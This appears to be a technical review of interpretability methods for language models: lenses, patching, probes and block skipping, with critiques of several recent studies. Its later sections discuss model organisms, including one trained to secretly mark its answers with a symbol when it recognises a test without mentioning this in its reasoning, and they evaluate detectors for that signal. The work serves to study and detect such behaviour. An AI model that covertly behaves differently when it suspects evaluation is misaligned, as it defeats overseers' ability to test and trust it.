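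The transfer penalty is a map's loss at a new block minus its loss at its own block. It mixes the effect of a change in coordinates with the effect of added information, since later states usually contain more information about the next word. Suppose a map has a loss of 4.0 at its own block and 3.9 at a later block, where the native map has a loss of 3.2. The penalty is −0.1, as if the coordinates hadn't changed, yet the moved map's loss is 0.7 higher than the native map's. This difference between the two maps at the same block is a better measure of the coordinate change.

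### Swapping whole states

Whole-state patching uses the model's own later blocks in place of a lens or probe. As in Patchscopes, researchers copy the state at one position and block from one run into another, but here the second prompt is an ordinary prompt whose token positions match those of the first. If the model then gives the first prompt's answer, the copied state contained enough for the later blocks to produce it. Repeating this at every block shows where the content becomes usable at that position.

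The earlier prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can be paired with the same sentence about a tennis player. If attention carries the sport to "of" in the middle of the network, copying the state at "of" from one prompt to the other should have little effect in early blocks and switch the answer in later ones. Copying the state at the athlete's name should have a strong effect in early blocks and none once the sport has reached "of".

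If a lens's readout flips between two blocks but patching works equally well at both, the flip probably doesn't mark where the model gains or loses the information that distinguishes the two prompts. However, patching can't show what form that information takes. A copied state could switch the sport in the model's answer because it contains "basketball", or because it contains "Jordan" and later blocks can still look up the sport. Adding or removing a single direction in the state would be more specific, but if the direction comes from a lens, the result depends on that lens again.

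Patching also becomes trivial after the last block, because copying the state at the position that predicts the next word copies the prediction itself.

### Skipping and reordering blocks

When a model skips a block, the next block receives the state that the skipped block would have received. If the model's answer stays the same, the skipped block added nothing essential to it, and the later blocks could still read the old coordinates. Swapping two blocks is a stricter test because each must work on a state it doesn't normally receive. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, cite earlier work in which models kept most of their next-token accuracy when researchers deleted or swapped middle blocks. Like the block deletions in Pythia 6.9B, this result makes large, sudden coordinate changes in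 the middle blocks unlikely.

A linear map can also replace the skipped block. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose less when they replaced the most linear blocks with linear maps than when they only removed them. They trained the maps to imitate the original blocks' outputs, so the improvement doesn't come from a plain least-squares map.

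Yom Din and colleagues separately replaced the attention, MLPs and normalisations in GPT-2's blocks with linear maps. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or normalisations, even though the linear maps can't bring in information from other positions. They suggest that attention in late blocks may add important information only in more delicate cases. Retrieving "basketball" at "of" could be one of those cases, so we can't tell what happened on a particular prompt from an average over ordinary sentences.

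### Case one: counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models did little better. Yet linear probes at the last token of the word gave the right count more than 80% of the time in most blocks. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right answer, which late blocks then suppress.

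The probes pass a test of presence, since none of the test words appeared in training. Datta and colleagues argue that this makes a control task unnecessary. It does rule out memorising whole words, but a probe could still learn the letters in tokens that training and test words share. The 80% is also an average over tasks of different difficulty. For a rare letter, there may be enough words only for counts of 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time.

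A larger problem is that a probe could succeed even if the model hasn't counted anything. Each probe handles a single letter, so the probe for "p" could get the number of p's from a state that encodes how "apple" is spelled. To check for this, one could run the probe on prompts that ask about a different letter. If it still predicted the number of p's equally well, its accuracy would not be evidence that the model had computed the answer to the question.

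The study trained a new probe at each block, so it can't show whether the count stayed along the same direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, than at the word. This fits the idea that some of the information doesn't reach the end of the prompt, which is a different failure from late suppression.

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This gap has to be positive at the end because they selected wrong answers. It can grow even when the correct answer also becomes more likely. For example, if an early readout gives both digits a probability of zero, and the output gives the wrong digit 0.5 and the right one 0.2, the gap has grown by 0.3. Tracking the correct digit's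 probability on its own would show whether it ever falls.

Patching partly supports the rest of the account. Information about the word and letter moved to later tokens from the middle blocks onward. The main evidence for suppression was a single attention head in Qwen2.5-3B. Copying in its state from the unaltered prompt moved the output 10 to 15% in the wrong direction. These patches also used prompts on which the model leaned toward the right count, whereas the logit-lens results came from prompts it got wrong. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected components and check whether accuracy rises above chance.

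### Case two: one word, two meanings

Scott and colleagues compared hidden states for ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about money. The cosine distance between the two states peaked in the middle of each model and then fell, while the KL divergence between their logit-lens readouts kept rising. They also copied whole states between matched sentences and measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the source sentence. These are the results for words with unrelated meanings:

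| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late blocks | Match after copying: early, middle, late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The distances don't show that the meanings converge, because cosine distance can fall when a block adds the same vector to every state. For example, the states (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a cosine distance of 1.28. If a block adds (10, 0) to both, the distance drops to 0.17, although the difference between the states is unchanged. In the shared-map test, this change would be part of c. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for directions common to all states. Subtracting the average state at each block before computing the cosine would remove this effect.

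The rise in KL divergence is just as hard to interpret, because KL divergence depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two tokens give a divergence of 0.46 nats. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises it to 10 nats, while the cosine distance stays the same. In GPT-2's late blocks, the average divergence was 16.45. If the unit is the nat, tokens that are likely in one sentence are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. That is implausible for ordinary next-word predictions. The method description mentions multiplying the states by the unembedding but not the final normalisation. Leaving out that step could produce such extreme values, and the divergence would then rise simply because hidden states grow longer with depth.

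Some of the sentence pairs can't test the meaning of the word. One pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These models process text from left to right, so their states at "pen" are identical in both sentences. The pair still passed a check that the next-word predictions differ, so that check must have used a later position.

In Llama, Scott and colleagues also compared the ambiguous words with words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle blocks was 0.22 for the reordered sentences and 0.55 for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the ambiguous pairs differ in wording as well as meaning. Two different sentences that both use "bank" for a riverside would be a better control.

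This study comes closest to passing the whole-state patching test. The matches near 100% from copying late states are weak evidence, because the copied state was probably at the position that makes the prediction. Otherwise, copying it at the end would have had little effect. The middle blocks are more informative. The pairs were chosen so that fewer than 40% of the top tokens matched before copying, and copying a middle state raised the match to between 66 and 79%. So the states contained much of what the output needs well before the last blocks.

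The zeroing experiment is harder to interpret. Scott and colleagues set the hidden state at one block to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences remained later. In Llama, the cosine distance fell by only 4 to 14%, but the KL divergence fell by 95 to 100%. Unlike skipping a block, zeroing removes the old state along with the update, so we can't attribute a large drop to what that block computed.

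Patching also doesn't show whether a linear map could separate the two meanings at a given block. Scott and colleagues leave testing this with probes to future work. One could train a probe at a middle block and apply it at the late blocks, using sentences that differ before the ambiguous word. This would show whether the distinction stays along the same direction while the cosine distance falls.

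## Does a hidden state have one correct reading?

Whole-state patching can show that a state contains enough to change an answer, but not what the state means. Decoding lenses assign it a meaning, but they contradict one another. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that every hidden state still has one true meaning, which the model itself determines, and propose the Geometric Lens to read it.

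### A meaning fixed by the model

The argument starts from the final state, whose meaning they take to be the model's most likely next token. The unembedding divides the space of final states into cells, one per token, and a state lies in the cell of the token with the highest score. Ma and Wolfinger give each cell a centre, w_v/2, and a weight, b_v + ‖w_v‖²/4, where w_v is the token's row of the unembedding and b_v is its bias (often zero). A state z belongs to the token with the smallest value of

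‖z − w_v/2‖² − b_v − ‖w_v‖²/4 = ‖z‖² − (w_v · z + b_v)

Since ‖z‖² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value. The cells therefore show the model's usual choice of top token.

To label earlier states, they use a known property of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network acts as a single linear map, so its input space splits into regions with one linear map each. Attention breaks this pattern because its weights depend on the states it compares. But when a text has only one token, attention has nothing else to look at and becomes linear too. The Geometric Lens therefore treats a position as if it were alone from some block onward:

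1. Take the hidden state at one position after block ℓ.
2. In every later block, set that position's attention weight on itself to 1 and on all other positions to 0.
3. Run the remaining blocks, with their MLPs unchanged, and read the top token.

The lens needs no fitting corpus or target prompt, and it gives one reading per state. The same is true of the logit lens, so the fact that a lens gives only one reading doesn't show that the reading is correct.

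The linear regions don't quite supply the labels either. Suppose token A scores x and token B always scores 1. This network is linear everywhere, so it has only one region, yet the top token changes from B to A as x rises past 1. We have to divide the regions again wherever the top token changes, and each label is then just the result of step 3.

### Two examples from Phi-2

Ma and Wolfinger first give Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 blocks, the prompt "The capital of France is". The vocabulary has one token for "Paris" with a leading space and another without, and only the token with the space continues the sentence properly. In the Geometric Lens, both tokens rise at a similar rate in the early blocks. The token without the space ranks highest at around blocks 20 to 25, then drops sharply, and the token with the space takes the top rank. Neither the logit lens nor Patchscopes shows this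 peak. Ma and Wolfinger infer that the model retrieves the fact first and works out the grammar later.

The second prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then has the model complete a sentence about which city the Louvre is in. Phi-2 answers "Lyon", although the swap doesn't affect Paris. Of the three lenses, only the Geometric Lens ever ranks "Paris" first at a middle block. The paper doesn't claim that every model switches between the two forms of "Paris", or that the lens always finds the right city.

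They also wrote 100 prompts of the second kind for each of three cities and took each lens's top word at block 20 as its answer. The models' own answers were right on 0 to 19% of prompts. Each entry below gives the accuracy of the logit lens, Patchscopes and the Geometric Lens, in that order:

| Model | Paris | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.56 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.13, 0.49 |
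| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.61 | 0.16, 0.27, 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.29, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07, 0.02, 0.13 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.28 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.36 |

The Geometric Lens wins 11 of the 12 comparisons and ties the other. Some of its leads are too small to be conclusive with 100 prompts, but on Berlin they are large in all four models. Ma and Wolfinger chose block 20 because the Geometric Lens tended to give factually correct words near that block in Phi-2, and this choice may favour it. Comparing each lens at its own best block, chosen on separate prompts, would be fairer.

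A larger problem is that every right answer is a capital, and every prompt names two other cities in the same country. A lens that returned the capital of whichever country the prompt mentions would score 1.00 without using the landmark. Testing landmarks outside the capital, in cities such as Nice or Liverpool, would show whether the Geometric Lens uses the landmark.

They leave the J-lens out of the comparison on the grounds that it depends on a sparsity level and its decomposition isn't unique. But the J-lens's ranked list of tokens doesn't need a sparse decomposition, so they could have included it.

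### Does the theory describe Phi-2?

A copy of Phi-2's configuration on Hugging Face lists its activation function as a form of GELU, a smooth curve without ReLU's sharp corner, so Phi-2 lacks the exact linear regions the theory needs. For such models, Ma and Wolfinger replace each smooth function with a small ReLU network that approximates it closely enough to preserve the top token on a given dataset. The top token stays the same if the error in each score is less than half the gap between the top two scores. But many different ReLU networks can approximate the same curve, each with its own regions, so the regions depend on the choice of approximation as well as the model.

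A second difficulty is that normalisation can move a state into a different region. Ma and Wolfinger say that RMSNorm, which divides a state by its root mean square, leaves it in the same region. But RMSNorm turns (3, 3) into (1, 1), and a ReLU unit that switches on when the first coordinate exceeds 2 is on at (3, 3) and off at (1, 1). Phi-2 also doesn't use RMSNorm. In the .NET version of its code (*Module\Phi2DecoderLayer.cs*), each block applies LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates.

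The lens still works, because step 3 gives a top token whatever the activation function or normalisation. The theory of linear regions therefore doesn't make the reading definite, and it can't make it correct either. The case for the lens depends on whether step 2 is the right thing to do to the model.

### What happens when attention stops?

In an ordinary run, an attention head might give a position a weight of 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on earlier tokens. The Geometric Lens removes the earlier tokens' contribution and raises the position's own weight to 1, so the head adds ten times as much of the position's own content. Another rule could remove the earlier tokens' contribution but leave the position's own weight at 0.1. Both rules cut off the context, but they might give different top words.

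Ma and Wolfinger's rule has the advantage that the model follows it exactly for single-token texts and at the first position of longer texts, where there are no earlier tokens to attend to. In the capital-of-France example, the lens gives the state at "The" the same label in every block. Ma and Wolfinger take this as confirmation that these states share a cell, but the lens couldn't have given any other result, because it performs the same computation as the model at that position.

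At later positions, the state already contains information from other tokens, and the model never stops attending to those tokens partway through a run. The Geometric Lens therefore describes a run that doesn't occur. That alone is no reason to reject it. The logit lens makes a bigger change by dropping the later blocks entirely, while the Geometric Lens keeps the model's own MLPs and so needs no fitted approximation to them. Its readout also has a clear meaning, which is what the model would predict if this position received nothing more from the rest of the text.

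This is different from asking what the model has computed by block 20, because the MLPs after block 20 still run and can look up facts. The fictional-world result fits two explanations. The model may have computed "Paris" by block 20, and later attention then replaced it with "Lyon". Or the state may have contained only the Louvre and a request for a city, which the later MLPs would have turned into "Paris" if attention hadn't interfered. Under the second explanation, "Paris" appears only in the lens's run.

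Rerunning the lens with the later MLPs switched off one at a time could help separate them. If "Paris" disappears when a certain MLP is off, the model may not have finished computing it by block 20, or that MLP may have been translating a finished answer into the output's coordinates. Patching the state into an ordinary run would help decide between these explanations. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that they haven't yet addressed causal intervention.

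Cutting late attention could also produce the form without the space, if the model uses that attention to determine that a space is due. Reducing the attention gradually would show whether the peak depends on removing all of it.

### One state, several questions

There are good reasons to want a single standard. If researchers can choose among lenses after seeing the readouts, they can pick the one that gives the expected word and explain away any strange readout as the answer to a different question. A standard based on the model's own weights removes this freedom. It also seems reasonable that a state's meaning should depend on the network that will use it rather than on a corpus or a second model.

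The opposing view is that a reading is correct only relative to a question. The hidden state at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows why:

| Question about the state at "Jordan" | Likely answer | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| What information is present? | basketball, Chicago and much else | a probe with controls |
| What will later positions use? | basketball | patching or removal |
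| What comes next? | a word such as "plays" | the model's output |

The Geometric Lens addresses only the last row. It cuts the position off from the others and reads the next word there. Suppose it gives "plays" for Jordan and for a tennis player. The two states then have the same label, but swapping them would change the sport the model outputs at the end of the sentence. So the label can't be the whole meaning of a state.

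A defender of the single correct reading could add a second label for each state's effect on later positions, and a third for information that the model stores but doesn't use. But that would mean accepting several correct readings, each for a different question.

On this view, a reading can still be wrong, because once the question is fixed, the answer is a fact about the model. Researchers have to state the question before they see the readout, or they can excuse any result. This view keeps most of the appeal of a single standard, and it seems better. The Geometric Lens is then one more useful instrument, for measuring what a position can predict without further context.

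A hidden state can have more than one correct reading, even when we know exactly how the model works. A compiled transformer, for example, has weights generated from a known program, so the programmer knows which variables each state stores. A single state might store the current word, its position and a running count. All three would be correct readings, and the programmer would also know which of them the next step uses.

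### Matching the output in the wrong way

A much smaller model with a known mechanism shows that a replacement can match a model's outputs without computing them in the same way. In Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two ReLU units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder, a sparse replacement that predicts a layer's output from its input. On varied data, it learned almost exactly these units. Then he repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra unit that activates on p and outputs p, though the original layer processes p the same way as any other input.

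The new unit has the form p · ReLU(λ p·x − b). With λ = 1 and b = 2, it returns p correctly at p but returns zero at (1, 1, 0, 0, …), so it has only memorised one case. Even at p, its derivatives differ from those of the real layer. A small change to the first coordinate changes only the first output in the real layer, but changes the first three in the memorised unit. When Olah penalised the difference between the two sets of derivatives during training, the memorised unit disappeared.

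He presents this as a preliminary note to be read with low confidence, and a transcoder isn't a lens. But a tuned lens also learns to match outputs, so it too could match them using a different computation from the model's. Olah similarly distinguishes modelling what activations contain, where an error is less misleading, from modelling how the network computes.

### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to interpret. Oskin gives each feed-forward unit two inputs, A and B, between 0 and 1. Some units compute A × B, which is high when both are present, and others compute A × (1 − B), which is high when only A is present.

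To make each input v settle near 0 or 1, training penalises v(1 − v). With mean μ, the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var(v)

An input that is 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An input that is always 1 also has a penalty of zero, and it is easy to read but contains no information about the text. Training pushed inputs towards such constants until Oskin required each one to keep a minimum variance. After this change, 78% of the feed-forward inputs gave clear signals that varied with context.

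These models provide only part of an answer key. We know that a unit combines A with B, but someone still has to work out what A and B mean from the texts that activate them. A unit can also detect a feature clearly even when its output doesn't decode to a word, so asking for its one correct reading would hide the difference between the feature it detects and the output it writes.

### A model with a secret signal

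In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) went further by training a model to label its own state. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, learned to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They trained it first on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way, then on reasoning from which another model had removed remarks about tests and the symbol.

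The symbol does respond to the idea of evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers. Telling the model in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, and telling it that this wasn't one lowered the rate to zero. But the symbol is an imperfect label for awareness in general. Across prompts, it correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (rank correlation 0.42) but not with its remarks about the intent behind a request (−0.09). A lens that correctly detected suspicion about someone's intent could therefore score worse for it.

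Donnelly and colleagues fitted a J-lens on the original model, so the lens couldn't learn what the symbol meant. They scored each state using the probabilities the lens gave to words about evaluation, deployment and unrelated subjects, combined in 22 ways. They also tested ten probes and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random case with the symbol scores higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results just before the model starts to reason:

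| Prompts | J-lens, "Anthropic" readout | J-lens, best of 22 | Best of 10 probes | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The two J-lens columns apply the same lens to the same states and differ only in which words they count and how they combine them. Those choices move the median from near chance to 0.717. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 22 readouts using the same data on which they report its score. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a method can do well on BBH without detecting any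 awareness. Without BBH, the best J-lens readout has a median of 0.657.

Some of the errors may not come from the lens. The symbol comes at the end, and the model may recognise the test only while it reasons.

The correct reading of a hidden state can depend on the question being asked, as one of the probes, TH-16, shows. TH-16 is a direction that separates prompts about evaluation from prompts about deployment. Adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, so the direction can make the model signal a test. But as a probe it had a median AUC of 0.485, which is no better than guessing, so its natural strength at this position mostly doesn't show on which prompts the model will signal a test.

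### The same behaviour from different training

All of these numbers come from one model and one training recipe. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the recipe matters. They trained 61 models of about one billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

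For the logit lens and the J-lens, Szablewski and colleagues subtracted the original model's hidden states from the trained model's on general text and decoded the difference. The score was the total probability of words related to the habit among the top 100. Scores varied widely between training methods, and the methods ranked differently from one habit to another. The two lenses gave partly similar results, but these results aren't fully independent, because the researchers kept the best of three blocks and the lenses are identical at the last one.

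The effect can be large. The activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the trained models, but in 16.3% when a different base model had learned a habit from answers written by one of the trained models. The habit was about as frequent in both groups.

Models trained on new synthetic data for the submarine habit were generally harder to read, even with the same training methods. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the cake models.

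A low score here doesn't necessarily mean the lens failed. Szablewski and colleagues matched the models' behavior on prompts that trigger the habit, but took most of the hidden states from other text. A model that mentions submarines only in military contexts doesn't need to represent them when answering a question about gardening. Some training methods may leave traces of submarines in all contexts, which makes the habit easy to find, while others may confine the traces to those that trigger the habit. Also reading the hidden states on trigger prompts, before the word "submarine" appears, would help distinguish a concept the lens missed from one that wasn't there.

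The same applies to the symbol in Qwen3.5-27B. Another training recipe could produce the same signals on the same prompts but give the J-lens a much higher or lower AUC, so the 0.717 depends on both the lens and the training.
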